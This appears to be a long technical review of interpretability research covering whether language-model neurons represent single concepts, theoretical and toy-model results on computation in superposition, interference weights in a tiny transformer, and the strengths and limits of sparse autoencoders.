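They translated output vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in each input number affects each output number. The J-lens averages these matrices over many token positions to estimate how a vector added at a given layer typically affects which words the model is ready to output. For the "John" neuron, which activates for both a password cracker and a Gospel, the result is simply "John".

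A neuron has only one output vector, which explains part of this consistency. But that vector could easily have been the sum of two unrelated directions, one promoting "John" and the other "river", so the finding that this is rare is informative.

The 1% is a share of cases, not of neurons. A vector containing both "John" and "river" might seem to contribute only "John" in a passage about the Gospels, because "river" is an unlikely next word there. The J-lens is also better suited to effects that correspond to words. A list of words would poorly describe a neuron that marks a token as the second item in a list, or one that suppresses a group of later neurons.

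The lens is also noisy. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026, some token positions give very noisy gradients that corrupt the average, and a newer version of the lens works mostly by discarding the groups of activations that produce poor readouts. The noise could make a neuron look mixed by adding irrelevant words to its readout, or it could lead an auditor to dismiss a real second concept as noise.

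Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This makes sense, since all the later layers read the same residual stream. Earlier researchers had found that the representation of a concept seems to change from one layer to the next, in which case the same output vector could mean one thing at layer 12 and another at layer 30.

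A neuron can even write the opposite of what it reads. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output vectors of neurons in 12 models. In the early and middle layers, the two vectors typically point in somewhat similar directions, so a neuron that detects something adds more of it. In the last layers, they typically point in somewhat opposite directions, so the neuron removes part of what it detected. An accurate description of the texts that activate such a neuron could still give the wrong idea of its effect.

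Some neurons appear to mix unrelated concepts only because of how they were studied. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions until the team noticed that it was often detecting that "boat" would come next. Their tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

A neuron with a clear output but mixed inputs should be better for changing a model's behaviour than for detecting concepts, and Shone and Dunlap's results fit this prediction. The neurons they selected steered models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword search but were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers' advantage could also come from those labels, which the neurons didn't need.

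### Weak activations and larger models

Most of the evidence that neurons represent single concepts comes from strong activations. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Weak activations are harder to describe. Cammarata finds that they mostly relate to the neuron's main concept. For example, the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages or to steam engines. But in the SoLU models of 2022, many weak activations of a neuron for "left" and "right" were unrelated to those words.

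How much this matters depends on whether the model uses weak activations. On average it seems to use them little, since removing the weakest 92.2% raised the loss by only 2.9% in an experiment by Tigges and colleagues. But a small average increase can include large increases on rare tokens. Suppose a fact matters on one token in 10,000, and removing the weak activations cuts the probability of the right answer there by a factor of about 150. This adds 5 to the loss on that token but only 0.0005 to the average. Toy models predict that rarely relevant features are also the ones that will share neurons.

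The 92.2% figure also excludes part of the model. In each layer, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends a token to a few blocks of neurons, called experts, and to a shared expert that is always on. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts but removed none from the shared expert. inneratom-ai recounted with the shared expert included and found that they had kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. When neurons in the shared expert could be removed on the same terms as the rest, the model needed 12% of its active neurons to stay within the same rise in loss.

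Under the same 2.9% limit, all four families of dense models in the study, which use all their neurons on every token, follow the pattern of Gemma 3, with larger models needing a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
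| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the total number of neurons grows 36-fold while the share needed falls by less than half.

If anything, the rule is looser for large models. No model can predict text perfectly, so part of the loss is unavoidable. If that part is 1.7, a rise of 2.9% is about 7% of the avoidable loss for a small model with a loss of 3.0, and about 19% for a large model with a loss of 2.0. With a rule based on avoidable loss, the number of neurons would probably rise even faster.

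These counts are compatible with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because the tasks are different. The 200 neurons account for one contrast between two verb forms, with all other neurons held at their averages, while the 286,000 have to account for nearly everything the model predicts about a token, with all other neurons set to zero.

The study by inneratom-ai measures how many neurons a model needs, which is weak evidence about whether each neuron mixes concepts. A larger model with more specialized neurons might well use more of them on each token, because it draws more distinctions. The result is a bigger problem for the hope that single-concept neurons will make a model easy to understand, since nobody can read 286,000 neuron descriptions for every token, even if the descriptions are good.

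In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence of how neurons change with model size. They looked for neurons with similar activation patterns in independently trained models, counting two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart over about 10 million tokens of text. In language models of roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matches grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, going from 40,000 neurons to 2 million multiplies the matches by about 10 but cuts their share of all neurons to about a fifth of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

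The matched neurons became more selective as models grew, while the rest remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this with superposition, in which the most useful features get a neuron each and every network mixes the remaining features differently. This fits the prediction that different training runs will combine unrelated features differently. But a neuron without a match could still represent a single concept. One model might have a single broad neuron where another has several specific ones, and these wouldn't match well. A neuron could also have low selectivity because it covers a broad category.

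Their explanation assumes that models have more features than neurons. Linsefors doubts this for MLP layers, partly because VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into separate components, found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons. That count would be too low if VPD missed some components.

### The choice of texts

A neuron can seem to respond to only one concept because the test texts include only one of its uses. If a second use accounts for one in 1,000 of a neuron's strong activations, someone who reads 100 random examples of those activations has about a 90% chance of missing it. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that the sentences that most strongly activated a BERT neuron could suggest one pattern in one collection of texts and a different pattern in another.

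For this reason, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) questions how far Goodfire's findings will generalize. It proposes testing descriptions on nonsense, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. A description is most useful if it predicts what a neuron will do in unfamiliar situations like these, and the passages it was based on are a poor guide to whether it does.

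In mixture-of-experts models, such as the one Tigges and colleagues studied, a router restricts what each neuron receives by deciding which experts process each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that neurons in these experts are significantly less polysemantic than those in dense models, and it describes the router as a filter that sends each expert a related subset of tokens. For example, a neuron that would respond to "charge" in physics, law and banking will look like a legal neuron if its expert receives only legal text.

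inneratom-ai tested how much of the selectivity comes from this sorting. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons' strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, made the neurons look almost as selective. In those models, then, much of the apparent cleanness comes from sorting similar tokens together. The study didn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it is, so the result may not carry over.

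Selectivity that comes from the router still describes what a neuron does in practice, because the neuron never processes tokens routed elsewhere. But it is weaker evidence about how neurons in general divide up concepts. In Cammarata's audits, dense and mixture-of-experts models were roughly similar, which suggests that routing isn't the main reason for the 90% figure.

### What counts as one concept

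Two studies can agree on what a neuron does and still disagree about whether it is polysemantic. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) break a neuron's activating texts into small units of meaning, group these into "semantic modes", and revise each mode's description by checking it against the neuron's activations. These descriptions match the activations significantly better than ones written in a single pass. *NeuronScope* presents its method as uncovering hidden polysemanticity. Tigges and colleagues also divide neurons into modes, but they present the small number of modes as a reason to think neurons are understandable.

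NeuronScope defines a neuron's modes by grouping texts by meaning, while Tigges and colleagues group activations by the circuits involved. Grouping by meaning would probably give the "John" neuron at least two modes, because password crackers and Gospels have little in common. Grouping by circuits could give it one mode if later layers use "John" the same way each time, or two if different earlier neurons activate it in the two settings.

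Words with several meanings cause a similar problem. Suppose a neuron responds to "bank" in passages about rivers and in passages about money. It mixes two unrelated concepts if concepts are meanings, but it may simply detect the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of superposition don't separate these cases, since two meanings of a word produce similar activations partly because they share the word. In the 12-layer models it tests, including GPT-2 and BERT, fewer than 1% of neurons in any layer clearly distinguished between meanings. A neuron that responds to both meanings of "bank" is therefore usually weak evidence that models combine unrelated concepts in one neuron.

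Any neuron can be said to represent a single concept if the concept is defined broadly enough, since "whatever activates this neuron" is also a category. It helps guard against this to require that a proposed concept be short enough to state in advance and that it correctly predict which new texts activate the neuron, including unusual texts and those that activate it only weakly, and which similar-looking texts don't. The V shape that Cammarata proposes for the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 could be tested this way, unlike a list of everything the neuron has responded to so far.

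inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of Cammarata's 90% claim. Its result will be easier to interpret if the labellers decide beforehand how weak an activation may be, which texts to sample, whether to judge inputs or outputs, and when two uses count as related. It would also help to have them label random mixtures of neurons without knowing which are which, to measure how often people find a single job where there is none.

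## How much computation interference allows

Audits show how trained models use their neurons, and the geometry of nearly perpendicular directions describes how a vector can hold features. Neither shows how much a model could gain by sharing neurons. Computing with features requires nonlinearities, and an MLP layer has only one per neuron. A layer computes in superposition if it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

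### Half a million ANDs from 10,000 neurons

The usual test case is the logical AND of two on-off features, which is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute it as $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, but with 1,000 features, using one neuron for each pair would take 499,500 neurons. Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni asked how many neurons are needed if only a few features are on at once. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that needs far fewer than one per pair.

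In one construction, each neuron connects to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1. The neuron then outputs the number of its features that are on, minus one, or zero if none are on. The readout for the AND of a particular pair averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both features.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each connects to each feature with probability 0.05. A neuron reads about 50 features, which make about 1,225 pairs, and each pair has about 25 neurons in common. With three features on, the average readings are:

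| State of the pair | Reading | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1.05 | 1 |
| One on | 0.10 | 0 |
| Neither on | 0.007 | 0 |

The 0.10 comes from the other two active features, each of which has a 5% chance of being connected to any given neuron. A cut-off at 1/2 correctly classifies nearly every pair, so the layer computes about 50 ANDs per neuron. Each neuron on its own detects only whether at least two of its fifty input features are active. The method depends on sparsity, because with 20 active features, a pair with only one active member would give a value of about 0.95, almost what a true AND should give.

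Hänni and colleagues proved that, for any fixed limit on the error, the number of neurons needs to grow no faster than the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features $m$. For a million features, $(\ln m)^8$ is 1.3 billion, so the theorem describes how the requirement grows but can't be used to estimate the size of a real layer. If the input features are themselves in superposition, one layer needs about $\sqrt{m}$ neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

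Deeper networks have a further problem. Each layer's small errors enter the next layer and can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correcting layer after every AND layer, which doubles the depth, and this version needs about $m^{2/3}$ neurons per layer. A rough count suggests where the exponent comes from. Suppose a layer has $d$ neurons, each connected to a feature with probability about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the features' directions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. A neuron then reads about $m/\sqrt{d}$ directions, and one active feature that it should ignore leaks

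$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{d^{1.5}}}$$

into it. This stays small only while $m$ is below $d^{1.5}$, or about 262,000 features for 4,096 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that the AND of every pair of features can be read from a wide enough layer with random weights and no biases. The readout for a given pair is the average output of the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign, minus the average output of the remaining neurons. If the weights have standard deviation 1 and only one of the features is on, both averages are about 0.40 and the difference is zero. If both features are on, the averages are about 0.80 and 0.33, because weights of the same sign reinforce each other.

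This is a problem for interpretability because a probe trained to detect "French and about cooking" in a model's activations might succeed even if the model never uses that combination. Hänni and colleagues suggest this could explain Samuel Marks's finding that probes can detect the XOR (one or the other but not both) of arbitrary pairs of concepts.

### What the weights have to specify

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved the first lower bounds in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. In their version, the network computes a chosen list of $m'$ ANDs, and both its inputs and its outputs are in superposition, so another layer can take the outputs as its input.

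The error-free case of the proof is a counting argument, which is easiest to follow for the related task of rearranging $m$ features into a given order. There are $m!$ possible orders, and each needs different weights, so for a million features the weights must hold about 18.5 million bits. A network with a single square weight matrix and 8 bits per entry would need at least 1,520 neurons to hold them. In general, the weights need on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits, so the number of neurons must be at least of order $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$. Adler and Shavit extend the bound to networks that make some errors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that the step from bits to neurons assumes a fixed depth and a fixed precision for each weight.

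The bound implies that $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features, which has the same form as the capacity of Kohonen's matrix. By contrast, representing $m$ sparse features without computing them can take as few as $\log m$ dimensions. Before this result, nothing had ruled out computing exponentially many features too.

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the limit, with about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons. It makes no errors, so layers can follow one another without correction. Part of the design sends each input to small, overlapping groups of neurons set aside for particular outputs. Later work found the same arrangement in toy networks trained by gradient descent. The guarantee is for a small, fixed number of active features. Allowing $v$ active features multiplies the number of neurons needed by about $v2^v \log m$, and $v2^v$ alone is 10,240 when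 $v = 10$.

Hänni and colleagues can use so few neurons because their network computes every pairwise AND. This is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute. The readouts, one per pair, select individual ANDs, but the neuron count leaves them out. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies the same task, treats the readout as a stand-in for a probe or for later layers that use many of the ANDs. In a real model, those later layers also take up capacity.

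All these bounds leave out constants. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works them out for a simpler arrangement, in which each AND has its own threshold unit that adds the readings of its two features. The sum should be 2 if both features are on, 1 if one is and 0 if neither is. With a million features in random directions, 40 of them on, and a cut-off of 1.5, the paper's formula gives about 10,200 dimensions for all the ANDs to be right with high probability. Far more pairs have one feature on than both, so false alarms are the main risk. Raising the cut-off therefore lowers the requirement, to about 7,200 dimensions, which is still more than the 4,096 in Qwen3-8B's residual stream.

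The requirement rises to about 11,200 at a cut-off of 1.5 if the *expected* number of errors must vanish. Errors cluster because one feature with an unusually high reading can cause errors in many ANDs at once.

### A hundred functions, fifty neurons

In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues published a toy model that appeared to learn such a solution in training. It had 100 sparse input features, each between −1 and 1, and had to output $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ for each one with only 50 ReLU neurons. Computing 50 of the functions perfectly and ignoring the rest would give an average squared error of 0.083 per active feature. The trained model's error was about 0.06, and it treated all 100 features alike.

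The gain came from somewhere else, as Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed. The model stored its inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions and supplied the "$x$" in the answer by reading them back along the same directions. The directions overlapped slightly, so the copy was imperfect and the neurons also had to correct it. Their real target was

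$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the mixing matrix $M$ adds a little of every other feature to each output.

$M$ gives the network something easier to learn, even though it adds to the task. Fifty neurons can't handle 100 equally important directions well, but $M$ makes some combinations of features matter more than others, and the network can concentrate on those. The neurons' directions lay mostly in the space spanned by $M$'s 50 leading eigenvectors. Making $M$ larger increased the gain up to a point, and removing it eliminated the gain. When the researchers moved a trained network to the task without $M$ and continued training, its error jumped to the level of the simple strategy or above.

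So that model was not evidence of computation in superposition, but a small change to the training does seem to produce it. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing matrix and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. One error of 1 adds as much to the squared loss as a hundred errors of 0.1, but it adds a hundred times as much to the fourth-power loss as those hundred errors combined. The fourth power therefore favours small errors on every feature over ignoring half the features.

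The network learned 50 functions and ignored the other 50 when trained with squared error. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/26 that of the best strategy without sharing. Every other exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly.

The solution looks much like the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. Each feature strongly activates five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves ten to twelve features. To check that the set of neurons identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation values produced by one feature and placed them on another feature's neurons. The output then matched the second feature for all pairs of features that used the same number of neurons. They also built a network by hand from a designed code and three adjustable numbers, and its loss was only 12%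 higher than the trained network's.

I think this shows convincingly that gradient descent can find such solutions, but it is weaker evidence about language models. The network computes only two functions per neuron, with two features active on average, and the sharing disappears when it is trained with the usual squared error instead. Language models are trained to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the right token. This loss also penalizes large mistakes heavily, but nobody has shown that it has the same effect.

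### A crowded stream and uncrowded neurons

Linsefors doubts that there is superposition in MLP neurons, partly because of her work on toy models of computation in superposition. She limits her claim to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since compression is unnecessary when a model has spare capacity. She gives four reasons of different kinds.

Her first point is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Suppose the layer in the AND network writes all its ANDs into a stream of 4,096 dimensions, each along its own random direction. With three features on, three of the ANDs are true. Most of the other 499,497 readings are exactly zero, but the layer also writes about 85,000 that are small positive numbers. By a rough calculation, these add up to a vector about 15 times as long as one true answer, which gives a later neuron that reads one answer an error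 of about 0.23.

Writing out only 100,000 of the ANDs reduces the error to about 0.10. Over 36 such layers, independent errors of that size would still add up to about 0.6. Writing out only 10,000 reduces the error per layer to 0.03, but each of those ANDs could have had its own neuron, with no leakage. We can therefore derive how the noise grows, at least for a given construction. Calling it too much is a judgement, because that depends on how much error a model can tolerate and on whether training finds something better than random connections.

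Her second reason, that the residual stream needs more compression than the neurons do, follows from the architecture, but it doesn't show that the neurons need no compression.

Linsefors also conjectures that correcting the errors is probably not worth the resources it takes. The construction of Hänni and colleagues uses half its layers for correction, which seems like a lot, but a trained network might find a more efficient way. Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus in GPT-2 small, regions where slightly changing an activation vector barely affects the output. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence that models do correct errors.

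The remaining reason is a measurement from parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights, instead of its activations, into parts. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, usually outer products of two vectors, and trains them so that the model needs only a few on any one input. A component reads one direction and writes another, and could involve a single neuron or many. In VPD, Goodfire's version of the method, the MLP layers had fewer live components than neurons. If the layers computed many more things than they have neurons, one would expect more components than neurons.

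The method might miss some components, but that inference also has another weakness. Parameter decomposition assumes that a matrix is the sum of the circuits that share it. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a case where this assumption fails. Two features share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, and the network has to double each of them. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding two circuits that each have a weight of 2 would give a weight of 4. A decomposition would therefore find one component where there are two computations. Whether this is common in language models is an open question.

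Linsefors's post also addresses the objection that language models store more facts than they have neurons. Her position doesn't require a neuron for each fact, since combinations of neurons with clear roles can identify far more people than there are neurons. Shone and Dunlap found something like this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Such a code can still count as superposition, so part of the disagreement is about what the word means, and Linsefors thinks the concept isn't that useful in practice.

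### Weights that nobody wanted

If the residual stream represents more features than it has dimensions, the resulting interference should be visible in the virtual weights. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one feature on another through the stream, calculated as the dot product of the vector the first feature writes and the vector the second reads. Because these vectors overlap, some virtual weights connect unrelated features. Interpretability researchers call these interference weights.

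Olah, Turner and Conerly demonstrated interference weights by comparing the original toy model's virtual weights with the ideal ones. The model is meant to copy each feature, so the ideal weights are 1 from a feature to itself and 0 otherwise. The virtual weights are the entries of $W^\top W$. In the pentagon arrangement, each feature has a weight of 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the two features beyond them, none of which copying requires.

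Interference can be defined in two ways. One definition compares each weight with its ideal value, and the other depends on whether removing the weight would raise the loss. Two networks trained with 100 features in 20 dimensions both had large useful weights, but their interference weights were unrelated to each other. In this simple case, a researcher could ignore small weights. In a harder version, where the network had to imitate a random circuit instead of copying its input, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size.

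### From "IN" to "utions"

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. The model has a stream of 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP's output using a larger set of more interpretable features. Then they wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

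The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the token "E" has to follow "IN". Yet the largest direct output weight from "IN" promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training set, so the weight can only hurt predictions. It exists because 4,096 tokens share 256 dimensions.

To sort the weights, Turner, Wu and Batson measured two things. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ to output token $j$, they estimate it as

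$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives token $j$. With $s = 1$, a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.00001 scores 0.00002. A weight of 0.5 to a token with probability 0.3 scores 0.026, over a thousand times more. Large weights can therefore be nearly irrelevant, if other parts of the model make their target implausible anyway.

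A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when it is removed:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if $j$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For the weight from "IN" to "utions", the indicator is always 0, and the logarithm is negative because $w$ is positive, so removing the weight always lowers the loss. The weight does little damage because it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When the weights are ranked by effectiveness instead of size, "E" rises to second place, behind "T", which does follow "IN" more often.

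The largest weights sometimes make sense. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they promote pieces of Chinese characters. Effectiveness is an imperfect filter, because helpful and harmful weights mix in the middle of the range. At the top, nearly all the weights are helpful, and the most effective exceed any harmful weight by a factor of ten or more. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total harm was about 8% of the total help.

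Many virtual weights are dispensable. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms). Training had lowered the loss by about 4.9 nats from the level of random guessing, so the removal undid about 0.2% of that improvement. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats.

The remaining weights are still far too many to read. Tens of percent of the sampled weights were measurably helpful, which implies tens of millions in the whole model, many times its original number of parameters. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 8 million weights, and preserving 99% about 45 million. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that the high count is due more to the choice of units than to the filter, and that the same model might need far fewer weights if described in terms of, say, languages or parts of speech instead of single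 tokens.

A model this small is enough to show that interference weights exist in a trained transformer. The "utions" example is especially clear because it links an input token directly to an output token, so it doesn't depend on anyone having found the right features. That link runs only through the residual stream, so the example fits the first half of Linsefors's claim but doesn't test the second half, which is about MLP neurons.

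The percentages may not hold for larger language models. Training stopped after about 98 million tokens, while the loss was still falling, and some of the bad weights might have shrunk with more training. The tiny model also has no normalization steps, so its virtual weights are exact, unlike those of ordinary language models. A larger model could have more or less interference. Random directions overlap by about 0.06 in 256 dimensions but only 0.016 in 4,096, which reduces interference. However, Qwen3-8B has about 37 vocabulary tokens per dimension, compared with 16 in the tiny model, and the features of its 36 layers share the same space.

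Measuring the helpfulness of virtual weights across a frontier model would be far too expensive at present. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suspected interference but had not measured whether those weights did any harm.

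## Whether sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses

If a model's activations are sums of many overlapping directions, a second network might be able to separate those directions. Researchers built the sparse autoencoder (SAE) on this idea, and it has become the main tool to come out of the superposition account. SAEs have found huge numbers of directions that people can easily name, but they also find such directions in untrained networks. Nameable directions are therefore weaker evidence for the superposition account than they seem, though many researchers take them as support for it.

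### Taking a sum apart

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE with an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list $f$ with one number for each learned feature, or latent. The decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. Each column of $W_d$ has length 1 and is the direction of one latent, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are biases. Training minimizes

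$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many latents at once.

The penalty could make the SAE find the right directions. Suppose a model represents three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with one active at a time at strength 1. A dictionary of those three directions reconstructs every activation perfectly, but so does a dictionary of four unit vectors along the positive and negative axes, so reconstruction error alone gives no reason to prefer either. If the first feature lies along the positive x-axis, the second is at (−0.5, 0.87). The axis dictionary needs two latents for it, so the penalty is 1.37 instead of 1 (in units of $\lambda$). Averaged over the three features, the penalty is 1.24 for the axis dictionary and 1 for the true one.

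The sparsity penalty also shrinks the coefficients. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1 gets a coefficient of 0.9, because that value minimizes $(1-f)^2 + 0.2f$. TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest latents for each input.

Compressed sensing offers much stronger decoders than a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) encoder, which applies a dot product followed by a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues worried that those stronger decoders might recover features that the model itself can't access. An SAE's encoder does about as much computation as one MLP layer, so the model could plausibly access the features it recovers.

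"Towards Monosemanticity" describes earlier attempts to train models without superposition, including some that allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose four features are equally common, never occur together, and each call for a different next token. A single on-off neuron has to help predict those tokens. If it responds only to the first feature, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If it responds to two of them, the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss even though nothing is in superposition.

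### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of their one-layer model. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and they mostly studied one with 4,096. The median latent scored 12 out of 14 for interpretability, compared with 0 for the median neuron.

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. One latent was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When they fixed this latent at ten times the highest value it normally reached, the model produced replies in which it was the bridge. Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list all the boroughs of London,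 but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

The steering test is better evidence that the model uses a feature than a readable label is. SAE training ignores how activations affect the model's output, so a latent's effect on behaviour is an independent check, as Bricken and colleagues point out. The bridge latent could have responded to the bridge and still had an unrelated effect on the output. But the test set the latent to ten times its natural maximum, which is far from normal operation, and it provides little evidence about the other 34 million latents.

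The dictionary sizes also don't measure how many features a model has. The researchers choose the size beforehand, and an SAE will usually use extra latents for something.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad latent from a smaller one. In the one-layer model, a single latent for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) became three, one of them specific to encoded ordinary text. All four latents are interpretable, so it's hard to say which dictionary contains the model's own features, and perhaps neither does.

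Absorption is a more serious problem. David Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024, using latents for a word's first letter. An SAE may have a latent that seems to represent "starts with S" but doesn't activate on "short", because a separate latent for "short" includes the "starts with S" direction. The sparsity penalty encourages this. If the two directions are perpendicular and both have strength 1, using two latents adds 2 to the penalty, while using one latent that points along their sum adds $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Anyone using the general latent to detect words starting with S would miss "short" without warning, and the latent's label would still seem correct on the examples that activate it.

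The penalty that picks out independent directions goes wrong when one feature implies another, which is common in text. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, try to fix this by nesting dictionaries. A small group of latents must reconstruct the activations on its own, then a larger group that includes the first must do the same, and so on. The small group has no room for a latent as specific as one for the word "short", so its general latents have to cover the specific cases.

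Two SAEs trained on the same activations can also end up with different latents. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that, in one case with 131,000 latents, only about 30% matched between SAEs with different random starting points. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* suggests that stopping training too soon is part of the problem. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when the directions found by different SAEs were no more alike than random ones. Their cosine similarity kept rising for over 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random level but still means an angle of 43 degrees between a direction and its closest match.

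### What the reconstruction loses

Researchers often test an SAE by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and letting the model continue. Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the usual score, "loss recovered", makes the damage look small because it uses setting the activations to zero as the baseline, which completely breaks the model. If the loss is 2 normally, 3 with the SAE and 13 with zeros, the SAE has recovered 91% of the loss.

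Bushnaq would instead ask how much training compute it takes to reach the same loss. If 1.7 of the loss is unavoidable and the rest falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15, close to the Chinchilla scaling law, then the SAE has raised the avoidable part from 0.3 to 1.3. Training a model to that loss would take less than a ten-thousandth of the original compute. Even an SAE that raised the loss only to 2.1, and so recovered 99%, would match a model trained with about one-seventh of the compute.

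By this measure, the best SAE Bushnaq knew of, with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, kept about a tenth of the model's compute. Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs kept between a hundredth and a tenth. Studying a circuit means inserting SAEs at several layers, which lowers the fraction further. The connections between latents also include interference weights.

Others in the discussion accepted the point about compute but didn't think it settled whether SAEs are useful. One suggested also judging them by how well people can explain when a latent activates, and another by how much they help with practical tasks. Both are reasonable ways to judge a tool, but the missing loss matters a great deal for deciding whether the latents are the model's features. A rare feature has little effect on average loss, so an SAE could miss most of a model's features and still score well.

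Larger dictionaries help only up to a point. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4 and fitted the normalized reconstruction error as

$$L = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where $C$ is the compute spent on the SAE as a fraction of GPT-4's own training. At $C = 10^{-5}$ the formula gives 0.24. The 0.09 would remain however much compute one spent. It might be noise, or it might be structure that doesn't fit the method. *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* discusses a weaker form of the superposition hypothesis in which only some features are linear, which would leave something for SAEs to miss.

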